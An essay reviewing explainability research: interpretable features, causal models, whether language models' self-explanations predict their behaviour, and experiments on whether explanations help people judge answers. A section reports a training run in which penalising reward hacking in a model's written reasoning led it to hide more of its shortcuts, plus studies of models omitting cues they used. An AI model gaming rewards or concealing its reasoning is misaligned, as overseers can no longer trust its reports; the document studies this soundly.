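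Suppressing the "Dallas" feature weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", so the state and the request for a capital can vary separately inside the model. The researchers chose to treat them as two concepts, but that choice reflects how the model behaves.

A successful intervention still doesn't confirm that a feature's label is fully accurate. If swapping features changes a model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", the original features might represent Texas, or only whatever links Dallas to its state capital. Researchers could test this by asking about the state's governor, largest city and neighbours, and checking whether the same swap changes all the answers. Interventions can also succeed for the wrong reason. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues showed that changing activations along a chosen direction can produce the predicted output by switching on a pathway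 that the model does not normally use.

Labelling a feature with an ordinary word also implies boundaries that nobody has tested. Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025), in *Ontologies in Design*, asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree, then added that the person asking was from Iran. The pictures were much alike, each with a symmetrical crown on an isolated trunk and no visible roots. To a botanist, the roots and the fungi attached to them might matter too. If a researcher labels a feature "tree", readers will each supply their own idea of a tree, just as users may dispute what a score labelled "empathy" measures. A list of what does and doesn't activate the feature would be safer, though less convenient.

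### Concepts without a human name

If human words fit badly, one option is to make new ones. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued for this in a 2025 paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They added a new word to a language model and trained only the list of numbers for that word, using examples of what it should mean. One new word let them control the length of replies, and another made repeated replies more varied.

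Length and variety are human concepts, so these examples show people teaching a word to a machine, which is easier than learning a machine's concept. In a follow-up study the same year, Hewitt and other colleagues asked models to describe their new words. Some of the descriptions contained "machine-only synonyms", words that people would consider unrelated but that have much the same effect on the model. This is some evidence that a model's groupings can differ from ours, as Coelho Mollo and Millière suspected, and that people can detect the difference.

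The best example of people learning from a machine comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without human games. In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for directions in its activations that separated the lines of play it preferred from worse alternatives. They kept the directions that seemed to be missing from human play and that they could teach to a weaker version of the program. To pass the teaching test, the weaker version had to choose better moves in positions it had not trained on.

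The researchers then tried to teach the concepts to four leading grandmasters. The players first solved chess positions on their own, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to positions that exemplified the same concepts, and finally solved new ones. All four improved. Four players are too few to rule out ordinary practice as the cause, and the researchers had decided in advance that a concept would be a direction in the activations. But if a chess idea was not yet familiar, they could hardly have read it into the program. The grandmasters also didn't need a name for the idea, since they learned by working through positions.

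This should appeal to Pafla and colleagues, because the grandmasters gained their understanding through practice. But researchers had to look inside AlphaZero to know which positions they should practise on.

### Variables chosen in advance

Pafla and colleagues make a related criticism of causal models of the kind that Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed. Someone who builds such a model lists variables and writes equations for how they affect each other. In the rice example, the variables might be where the rice spent the night, for how long, and what the chatbot advised. The builder can then use the model to work out, for example, what the chatbot would have advised if the rice had been in the fridge. Pafla and colleagues grant that such models are extremely powerful once people agree on the variables, but argue that in practice people often disagree about them.

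In 2005 Halpern and Pearl also defined explanation, and their definition depends on who is asking. Roughly, an explanation is a fact that the person does not know for certain and that would be a cause of the event in every situation they consider possible. *Explanations of Mathematical Statements* gives an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. If someone asks why Mr Johansson has lung cancer and already knows he worked with asbestos for years, telling them so explains nothing. They may need to learn that asbestos causes cancer.

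Mahon, Ford and Hackett (2026), in *A Definition of Good Explanations and the Challenges Explaining LLM Outputs*, likewise start from counterfactuals, or what would have happened if something had been different. They argue that a definition must also account for how strongly the listener already believes each fact an explanation could offer. Two people could then need different explanations of the same advice about rice, if one has never heard of spores that survive cooking and the other is a microbiologist who knows about the spores but doesn't realise that the chatbot has assumed a warm kitchen. A chatbot has little evidence of what either of them believes, which is one reason its explanations so often fail to tell people what they need to know.

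The same dependence on the listener appears in *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026), which describes a person by a model M of how a system behaves and a set of beliefs B about the situation. If M and B together do not account for an observation T, the person needs an explanation. A successful one is an addition X, such that

M together with B and X accounts for T

The explanation is counterfactual if X contradicts something in B, and action-oriented if it recommends what to do. This is close to what Pafla and colleagues want, because whether an explanation succeeds depends on the person who receives it.

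But these definitions don't fully answer their objection. X adds a fact to the person's beliefs without changing their model M, so it helps only if M can already represent that fact. Someone with no concept of a spore needs a better model before a fact about spores can help. Similarly, a causal model of the waiting room that contained only ticket numbers could never produce the bus accident as an answer.

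But people can repair a causal model, and its bad predictions often show that it needs repair. When ticket 31 comes right after ticket 9, a model with only ticket numbers has failed, and someone can add a variable for emergencies. Mae also had to choose variables to promise anything, and her announcement uses emergencies, exceptions and the next number. Causal models are therefore poor at finding the right categories, but good at showing the consequences of categories that someone has proposed.

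### How many redwoods?

Research on a model's internals isn't necessarily misdirected, even if practice determines what needs explaining. Pafla and colleagues conclude that it is, but one of Smith's own examples shows why that doesn't follow.

Smith owned an ancient redwood in California with large shoots around its base, some fifty feet high. In a reply to the philosopher Daniel Dennett that Corazzon reproduces, he asked how many trees there were, and answered that science has no answer and needs none. A forester pricing the felling would count the trunks, while a geneticist might count a single tree if the shoots had all grown from the same plant. What counts as a tree depends on their purposes, but each still has to examine the redwood to get the number, and either could get it wrong.

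The argument also needs the premise that whatever determines a question contains its answer. The model with the hidden goal is a counterexample. People ask why it recommends chocolate for soup because they want to make soup, and without that practice the recommendation would hardly need explaining. Yet part of the answer was a habit that training had tied directly to recipes, which researchers found in the model's activations. In the waiting room, by contrast, patients wanted to know why the queue had broken down, and the most useful answer was a bus accident, which no feature of the assistant could have revealed if nobody had told it. How much the internals contribute to an answer has to be worked out for each question.

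Leask and colleagues' advice on dictionary size fits this division of labour. An auditor worried about poisons may need separate features for individual chemical elements, while someone studying school essays may need only one for chemistry. Each chooses a level of detail to suit their purpose, then experiments on the model to find out whether features at that level affect its answers. Smith would probably have agreed, since he wanted to keep what is right in both realism and constructivism. He thought that people help to shape the categories, but that "we are not all that is here" and some accounts of the world are better than others.

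Morreale, Serrà and Mistufuji (2026) go further in *Emergent, not Immanent*. They conclude that an interpretation of an AI system emerges from the model, the people, the data, the tools and the setting together. They reject the assumptions that what needs explaining exists within the model, that researchers can find it there, and that researchers' tools have a negligible effect on it. They draw on Karen Barad, a physicist and philosopher who holds that observer, instrument and observed thing do not exist separately before they come together. Barad bases this view on diffraction in quantum physics, where particles sent through two slits build up a pattern of light and dark bands, but the pattern disappears if the experimenter measures which slit each particle went through.

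The dictionaries are good evidence against the last assumption, because whether Einstein was one unit or several depended partly on the tool. But random baselines are hard to explain unless something belongs to the model alone. In Heap and colleagues' experiment, the researchers, text and method stayed the same and only the weights changed. If a more careful measure then finds abstract features in the trained network and none in the random one, the difference has to come from the weights. Physicists reason the same way about the slits. The pattern depends on the apparatus, but anyone with the same apparatus can repeat the experiment, and the result may still differ from what the physicist expected.

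Morreale and colleagues also suggest interfaces that present several contrasting explanations and let people interpret them, and sketch one for a program that turns text into music. In the rice example, an interface might show one explanation that mentions bacterial growth and another that says the chatbot warns against any food left out overnight. The user could then ask about dry bread left out overnight. If the chatbot says the bread is fine, the second explanation is wrong, regardless of who proposed it.

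## Whether a model's own explanations predict what it will do

The question about dry bread tests the two explanations because they predict different answers to it. Researchers test self-explanations in the same way. A predictor, either a person or another model, sees how a model answered one question and predicts how it will answer a slightly different one. The more an explanation improves the predictor's accuracy, the higher its simulatability. Pafla and colleagues hold that asking a chatbot "why?" produces fluent reasons that are not dependably connected to its behaviour, as with the clinic chatbot whose reasons shifted along with its advice. If a model's reasons had nothing to do with its behaviour, they would not help the predictor.

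### Cues that models did not mention

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and their step-by-step reasoning supported (A) without mentioning the pattern. Later models trained to reason at length disclosed such influences only somewhat more often. When Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about a quarter of the cases where it had used one.

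So a model can leave the decisive cause out of its explanation. But these experiments don't measure how good explanations are when nobody has planted a cue, and they only work on models whose answers are changed by cues. Cues rarely change the answers of newer models, which *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls the vanishing signal problem. Anthropic acknowledged in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

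Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the deletion tests researchers use for highlights are unreliable for self-explanations too. A model may change its answer just because a comma was removed, or refuse to answer an oddly edited question. It can also give a review the same rating after researchers have removed every word that expresses an opinion, by relying on what it learned in training.

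### One or two details changed

Mayne and colleagues avoided odd edits by taking both questions from existing data. They used seven public datasets, on heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. For most datasets, they turned each table row into a short description followed by a question with two possible answers. One question was whether a man in his forties with a certain kind of chest pain and normal blood pressure has heart disease. The model under test answered the question and explained its answer. Separately, it answered a question about another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age and type of chest pain.

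Five other language models served as predictors. Each guessed the answer to the changed question twice, once knowing only the original question and answer, and once with the explanation as well. The researchers took 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset, 7,000 in all, and tested 18 models, including leading ones of late 2025. They measured the benefit of the explanations as Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG:

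NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the NSG is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33%. The explanations have reduced the number of wrong predictions by a third. An NSG of 100% would mean that every prediction was correct with the explanations, and a negative NSG would mean that the explanations made predictions worse.

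All 18 models scored above zero, from 11.0% to 36.5%. The last column of this table gives the share of explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Misled every predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
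| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The tiny Qwen model did worst on both counts, but beyond a modest size, bigger models did not reliably explain themselves better. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, had the highest NSG. Letting a model reason for longer added little. The explanations also helped predictors who read the chain of thought instead of the text written for users.

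Even with explanations, the predictors were wrong about GPT-5.2 nearly one time in five. Randomness accounts for some of these errors, since a model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly. Mayne and colleagues asked Qwen 3 32B the same questions many times and estimated that a predictor who always knew its most likely answer would reach an NSG of 78%. Predictors who were given Qwen's explanations reached less than half of that.

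Explanations also helped by making the predictors less likely to expect a changed detail to change the answer when it did not. In cases where the answer stayed the same, the predictors made this mistake 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. An explanation might reduce the mistake just by making the first answer look well founded, without teaching the predictor which details matter. The two strongest predictors made the mistake less often to begin with, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. A cardiologist might likewise learn less than a layperson from a model's reasons about a heart patient.

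### Reasons borrowed from another model

To test whether a model's own explanations help more than another model's, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG, even when the other model was stronger. For the GPT-5 family, the NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with those from other families.

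Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that a self-explanation reflects real introspection, because the model generates it by the same process as the answer and has no access to information about that process. The claim that it has no access is too strong, because attention may let a model that explains an answer it has just given use some of what led to it. Reasoning models could have drawn on their chain of thought, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't write one before answering, also had an advantage, though theirs was the smallest.

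Self-explanations have a real but modest advantage. Explanations borrowed from other models still gave about nine-tenths of the gain, so the predictors could have learned most of what they got from GPT-5's reasons about a heart patient by reading Claude's instead. The comparison also favored self-explanations, because the other models explained only their own answers. Nobody gave them a few hundred of GPT-5's answers and asked them to work out how it tends to answer. Mayne and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs.

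### Four men and four women

In one of the moral dilemmas, a car can continue straight on and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this explanation would expect it to continue again if the men and women were swapped. But in the swapped version GPT-5.2 swerved, and killed the men again. A preference for saving women would explain both choices. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

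The other datasets don't show that models in general write misleading explanations to cover up their biases. In the income questions, the risk of a misleading explanation went up when the person's education or occupation changed, but hardly at all when their sex, race or age did. Mayne and colleagues suspect that models mostly have trouble describing how they use the details that matter for the task. That doesn't fully explain the results for the breast cancer questions, where the degree of malignancy influenced answers the most, yet changing it did not raise the risk, while changing whether the patient had received radiotherapy did.

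How reliable the explanations are also depends on the subject. The average NSG was 43% for the diabetes questions and 6% for the moral dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B on the dilemmas it was −30%, which means the predictors did worse with the model's explanations than without them.

### Twenty-eight people try it

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, included human predictors. They collected answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 for yes-or-no questions that depend on unstated facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. Then they changed the questions in seven ways. For three of these, a language model wrote the new question. The other four drew on Grice's ideas about how people cooperate in conversation:

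| Change | Original question | Changed question |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a key word | Could a cheetah outrun a car? | Could a cheetah outrun a sports car? |
| Strengthen or weaken a quantity | Do all birds fly? | Do some birds fly? |
| Add background | Is this animal a good pet? | Is it a good pet, given that it is a large wild tiger? |
| Overturn an assumption | Did the king of France visit Berlin? | If France had a president and no king, would the president visit Berlin? |

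Two language models first acted as judges. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, with little difference between explanations written before the answer and those written after. These gains look much larger than those in Mayne and colleagues' experiment, but these judges could decline to guess, so part of the improvement probably came from guessing more often. The explanations also made the judges less likely to assume that a model would repeat its first answer. They made this assumption 20 to 30 percentage points less often when GPT-4's first answer was wrong and a language model had written the new question.

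28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to seven changed versions of each of 50 questions. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% without explanations to 63.4% with them, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. That is an NSG of 5% by Mayne and colleagues' formula. The volunteers' average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict what a model will do, but a gain of two percentage points among so few people could easily be chance. Practice may also have contributed, because the explanations came in the second phase.

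The volunteers' comments are more informative than the average. Volunteers did well when an explanation contained a rule that also covered the changed question. One volunteer read that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", but no longer knew what GPT-4 would answer when the question changed the conditions. Others dropped a correct guess because of a persuasive detail that turned out not to matter.

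The judges agreed with the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. This seriously weakens Mayne and colleagues' results as evidence about users, because all their predictors were language models. People may be worse than models at extracting information from an explanation, or the human result may be low because GPT-4 was an older model and the questions were about general knowledge. Giving the heart and income questions to human predictors would help decide between these possibilities.

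### A penalty reaches the written reasoning

Neither team gave the models a reason to hide anything, but training can do so by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning during a training run. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

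The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Over the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that usually accompany shortcuts became 26% more common. The model left 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned at the start and 36.4% at the end. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those features, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

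In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the scorer, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Google found this in one small run that was not part of any released model, and the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end. But the penalty made the reasoning look much cleaner while the behaviour got, if anything, worse. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the training was working.

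Other developers have made the same kind of mistake. Redwood Research describes several incidents at Anthropic in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). It warns that later models could partly inherit the habit if developers train them on affected reasoning, but notes that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely heavily on the chain of thought. A chatbot's users can't tell from the reasons it gives whether something similar happened during its training.

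### A forecast without a commitment

The models' own reasons helped model predictors with all 18 models, and slightly more than another model's reasons would have, so Pafla and colleagues are wrong if they mean that a chatbot's reasons are merely decorative. But the experiments support their main complaint, which is that nothing makes a chatbot act in line with what it writes. The clinic's score has to follow its weights, whereas GPT-5.2 did not have to follow its principle of inaction when it made its next choice. A self-explanation is more like a forecast of the model's behaviour. If it is right four times out of five, it can help a user choose which detail to change and test, but it is a poor substitute for the test.

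A model's explanation may predict its later answers better within a conversation than it did in these experiments. Mayne and colleagues had models answer the changed question separately, without the earlier explanation in the prompt. In a chat, the explanation remains part of the text the model uses to produce its next answer, so that answer may be more consistent with it. The explanation would then help the user predict the model's answers, but it would not give the same help to a colleague who opened a new chat.

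Developers could also try to train models so that their explanations better predict their behaviour, and Mayne and colleagues suggest rewarding models for a high NSG. A model could raise its score by describing its behaviour more accurately or by behaving more as it describes, and users would benefit either way. After Google's accident, though, developers would want to check the result with predictors and questions not used in the training.

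How much it matters that an explanation is unfaithful depends on what someone does with it. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, which is true for someone who wants to know how the model will treat the next patient. But a person who reads that spores survive cooking can check this against official advice, whatever led the chatbot to mention it. Herrewijnen and colleagues come close to this view when they recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for people to weigh.

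The tests also cover only a small part of what people ask chatbots. In the tables, someone had already decided which features describe a patient, and the predictor could see which had changed. A person asking about a bowl of rice has to decide which details to mention. They also get several sentences, not a yes or no, and Mayne and colleagues regard free text as an open problem for their measure. If the chatbot still told them to throw the rice away but dropped its warning that reheating would not help, a yes-or-no test would record no change.

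## Experiments on whether explanations help people judge answers

Someone who asks a chatbot about last night's rice wants to know whether the answer is right, and seldom wants to predict what the chatbot would say about another bowl. Pafla and colleagues argue that explanations can make it harder to judge whether an answer is right, because a convincing rationale for a wrong answer sometimes leads people to give up a correct one. The experiments they cite, along with some newer ones, show more mixed results.

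### Two acceptance rates

Overreliance means accepting a system's answer when it is wrong, so the obvious measure is the share of wrong answers that people accept. But anyone can bring that share down to zero by rejecting everything. A useful experiment therefore includes correct answers as well and compares two rates:

acceptance of correct answers = correct answers accepted ÷ correct answers shown

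acceptance of wrong answers = wrong answers accepted ÷ wrong answers shown

Suppose people accept 60% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones without explanations, and 80% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones with explanations. The explanations have made people more trusting, but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. An informative explanation would widen the gap between the two acceptance rates.

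People may accept a system's wrong answers because they already believed them, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the system misled anyone. Some researchers therefore ask for a person's own answer first, then show the system's answer and count how often the person switches.

Early experiments mostly used simpler systems than chatbots. In 2021 Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used linear regression models, which are simple enough to show people in full. The same year, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree with an AI system more often, whether or not it was right. In 2024 Si and colleagues tested language models as aids to fact-checking, with 16 people in each group. Explanations again made people more likely to accept wrong answers, although contradictions in the explanations could make them less likely to do so.

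### The founder of the Yuan dynasty

Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) tested highlights and written explanations on 136 people in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*. Each participant saw eight short passages, each with a question and an answer, and judged whether each answer was right. Half were wrong. All three researchers later co-wrote the argument for embodied explainability.

One question was which title Genghis Khan received after his death. According to the passage, it was Khagan, but the language model answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", a phrase from the same sentence. One highlighting method marked the words "posthumously declared", which made the wrong answer look well supported.

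Some groups saw highlights from one of two gradient-based methods, some saw highlights made by people, and some saw only the answer highlighted. Others read an explanation written by a person or by ChatGPT, or a supporting sentence from the passage. Two control groups got no explanation. The researchers told everyone that all the material came from an AI system, so that a preference for human work would not affect the results.

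People judged 79% of the answers correctly without highlights, 72% with human highlights and 81% with highlights from integrated gradients. On a separate set of questions, they judged 73% correctly without an explanation, 77% with a human explanation and 68% with one by ChatGPT. None of the differences in performance between groups was statistically significant. Across all groups, people accepted 95% of the correct answers and 48% of the wrong ones, although they could have checked the answers against the passage in front of them.

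Participants rated human highlights 1.2 points more helpful than those from integrated gradients on a five-point scale, but judged answers no better with them. The researchers suggest that unhelpful highlights may have made people read the passage more carefully. People who trusted the system more did worse, with a correlation of −0.38, partly because half the answers in the experiment were wrong, which made distrust useful. With a system that was right 95% of the time, the same distrust would have led people to reject many correct answers.

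The groups were small, some with only 15 people, and Pafla, Larson and Hancock acknowledge that they could have missed real effects. They cite a review by Schemmer and colleagues in which adding explanations to an AI system's advice could have an effect as small as 0.07 standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16 ÷ 0.07², or roughly 3,300 people per group, to detect an effect of that size reliably. So the lack of significant differences is weak evidence that highlights have no effect.

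In 2026 Pafla and colleagues cited this experiment when they wrote that saliency maps can increase confirmation bias. The experiment did not measure this effect. In the 2024 paper, the researchers proposed it as a possible explanation, partly because they had noticed their own preference for maps that highlighted the words they would have chosen.

### Brazil's share of South America

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a larger experiment with 308 people and registered their analysis plan in advance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from an invented assistant called Theta, which was right on four and wrong on four. Its replies came with or without a paragraph of explanation, and with or without three links to sources. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, including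 those for the wrong answers.

| Theta's reply | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When shown only the answer, people accepted more wrong answers than correct ones. The researchers had picked questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible to begin with. The 78% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots mislead people.

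Adding an explanation raised acceptance of correct answers by 11 percentage points and of wrong answers by almost 5. Adding links instead raised acceptance of correct answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.

Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer more often than those who did not (37% of the time, compared with 24%), but they still usually accepted the wrong answer. Careful people may be more likely to open links, so the links may not account for the whole difference. The links also led to real and relevant pages, which a chatbot's links don't always do.

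Some participants noticed flaws in the explanations. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta's claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it was consistent. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the three questions may also have differed from the others in other ways. The 70% acceptance rate is still discouraging, because the next few lines after these answers contradicted them.

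Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. Participants could write one, although they did not see a reply. When Theta gave a wrong answer, they wanted to ask a follow-up question 65% of the time without an explanation, but only 28% of the time with one. This is a problem for any design that relies on people to question a system, because a fluent explanation may satisfy them before they ask anything.

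### Eight exam problems

For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Vardhan Palod, Upasana Biswas and Subbarao Kambhampati wanted participants who could follow an explanation but not easily check the answer. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. Each participant judged eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned three dollars plus 25 cents for each correct judgment.

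Five groups of 25 people took part. One saw only the answer. Another also saw R1's chain of thought, or reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary of it. The fourth saw an argument that the answer was correct, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments.

| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap in points | "False trust" |
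|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

The paper also gives each group's precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, and its recall, the share of correct answers that people accepted. Since half the answers were wrong, these figures provide a check on the table:

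wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For the reasoning trace this is 76.0% × 0.421 ÷ 0.579, or about 55%. The same calculation gives 53% for the answer alone, 52% for the summary, 58% for the one-sided argument and 47% for the two-sided one, all close to the rates in the table.

Palod and colleagues found that traces raised acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points and hardly changed acceptance of wrong ones. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of correct answers by 14 points and of wrong ones by only 4. They conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" and increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right, which is too strong for the traces. Their figures also show that two-sided arguments and summaries each led people to accept more correct answers and reject more wrong ones than the answer alone did, although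 they write that only the two-sided arguments did so.

The paper defines false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. Although the paper is about false trust caused by explanations, this share was highest in the group that saw no explanation. The paper attributes this in a footnote to the participants' limited knowledge. But the way the share is calculated is enough to explain it, because this group accepted fewer correct answers than the others, so wrong answers made up a larger share of those it accepted.

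The differences between groups are also uncertain. Each group made about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so the standard error of the difference between the two-sided arguments and the answer alone is roughly

√(0.47 × 0.53 ÷ 100 + 0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. The observed difference was also about 7 points, so it could easily be chance. The traces' 15-point gain on correct answers is about twice its standard error. That is stronger evidence, but four judgments by one person are not independent, and with five groups to compare, some differences of that size may turn up by luck.

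It is also unclear how the two-sided arguments could have helped. For a correct solution to an integral, the model's argument against it listed mistakes someone might make, such as confusing 1 with −1 in one step, but did not find an actual mistake. Such a list may remind people to be careful, but it gives someone who can't do the mathematics little to check.

People found one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the system had reached its answer in 83% of cases, the highest share, and traces in 57%, the lowest. Yet R1 had produced the traces on the way to its answers, while another model had written the arguments afterwards. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they did not. With one-sided arguments, people judged more answers correctly when they found the argument helpful (60%) than when they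 did not (50%). So the finding that convincing explanations go with worse judgment applies to traces, and slightly to summaries, but not to explanations in general.

The best explanation also depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose a model were right 90% of the time and people accepted correct and wrong answers at the rates in the table. They would judge 72% of answers correctly with the trace (0.9 × 75 + 0.1 × 46), 66% with the two-sided arguments and 59% with the answer alone. If they accepted every answer without reading, they would judge 90% correctly. Two-sided arguments could still be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer is dangerous, as it may be in a clinic.

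### Questioning a loan classifier

People in these experiments could not find out how the system would respond to a change. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) gave people a way to do this, though with a loan classifier rather than a language model. The 306 participants decided whether each of ten loan applicants was creditworthy, first on their own and then with advice from the classifier, which was right 70% of the time.

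One group got only the advice. Another could explore it on a dashboard with five tools. One tool let people alter the applicant's details and see the new prediction, and another described the smallest change that would reverse the decision. This is close to what Dana wanted from the clinic's chatbot. Three more groups used the same tools through chatbots. Two of the chatbots were scripted, and one of those steered people towards the features they had considered important. The third ran on GPT-4.

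| Help with the advice | Correct decisions | Switched when the advice was right | Held firm when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Scripted chatbot | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Scripted chatbot with steering | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| Language-model chatbot | 63% | 48% | 11% |

The last two columns cover only cases in which a person's first decision differed from the classifier's. People with explanation tools switched to the classifier's decision more often than people without them, and they lost much of what they gained from good advice by following bad advice. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. When people with the language-model chatbot were right at first and the classifier was wrong, they kept their decision only 11% of the time. They were also worse than the other groups with tools at naming the features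 that mattered most to the classifier. Yet they spent the longest on the study, an average of 62 minutes compared with 22 for people who got only the advice.

The 11% is rough because the classifier was wrong on three of the ten applications, so each person could contribute at most three cases. He and colleagues also added the language-model group as a follow-up that was not in their registered plan. But people in all four groups with tools kept their own answers much less often than people in the group without them.

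He and colleagues suspect that the tools gave people an illusion of understanding. Another, simpler reason may be that none of the tools supplied outside information about the applicant or about lending, which people need to catch a mistake. Someone who raises an applicant's income and sees the prediction flip learns that the classifier uses income, but not whether this applicant will repay the loan. The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment did lead to outside information, which may be why they reduced the acceptance of wrong answers.

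The loan tools mainly helped people predict the classifier's decisions, which is only part of what Pafla and colleagues require of an explainable system. The experiment is still evidence that a system's dependable response to changes isn't enough to make people better at judging its answers. But it didn't isolate that effect, because people could choose among five tools and may have made little use of the one for changing details.

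### Feeling informed

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) used a language model to explain the charts that other explanation methods produce. A SHAP chart can show the importance, direction and size of many influences in one cloud of coloured dots. The researchers gave 128 people charts from seven decision scenarios, with and without explanatory text by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised people's sense of understanding by 0.35 points and their trust by 0.26, both on five-point scales. Both increases were statistically significant, and people with the least experience of such charts gained the most.

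These ratings show that people found the charts easier to follow, but not whether the text helped them judge the system, because a misleading text might have raised the ratings just as much. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure people's understanding objectively.

Other experiments give good reason not to use such ratings as a substitute. When Kim and colleagues asked people to rate how well Theta had justified its answers, explanations for wrong answers scored 5.51 out of 7 and explanations for correct ones scored 5.52. In Hong and Roth's experiment, the volunteers who predicted GPT-4's answers became much more confident but hardly more accurate. If explanations raise trust in good and bad systems equally, they don't help protect people from the bad ones.

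### Reading and acting

The results support part of the case for embodied explainability. Reading a plausible explanation is an unreliable way to find out whether an answer is right, and people often feel better informed than they are. But most participants could do little except read and decide. They couldn't ask again with a detail changed, challenge a step and get a reply, or try the answer out, so experiments like these can't show that acting on a system works better than reading its explanations.

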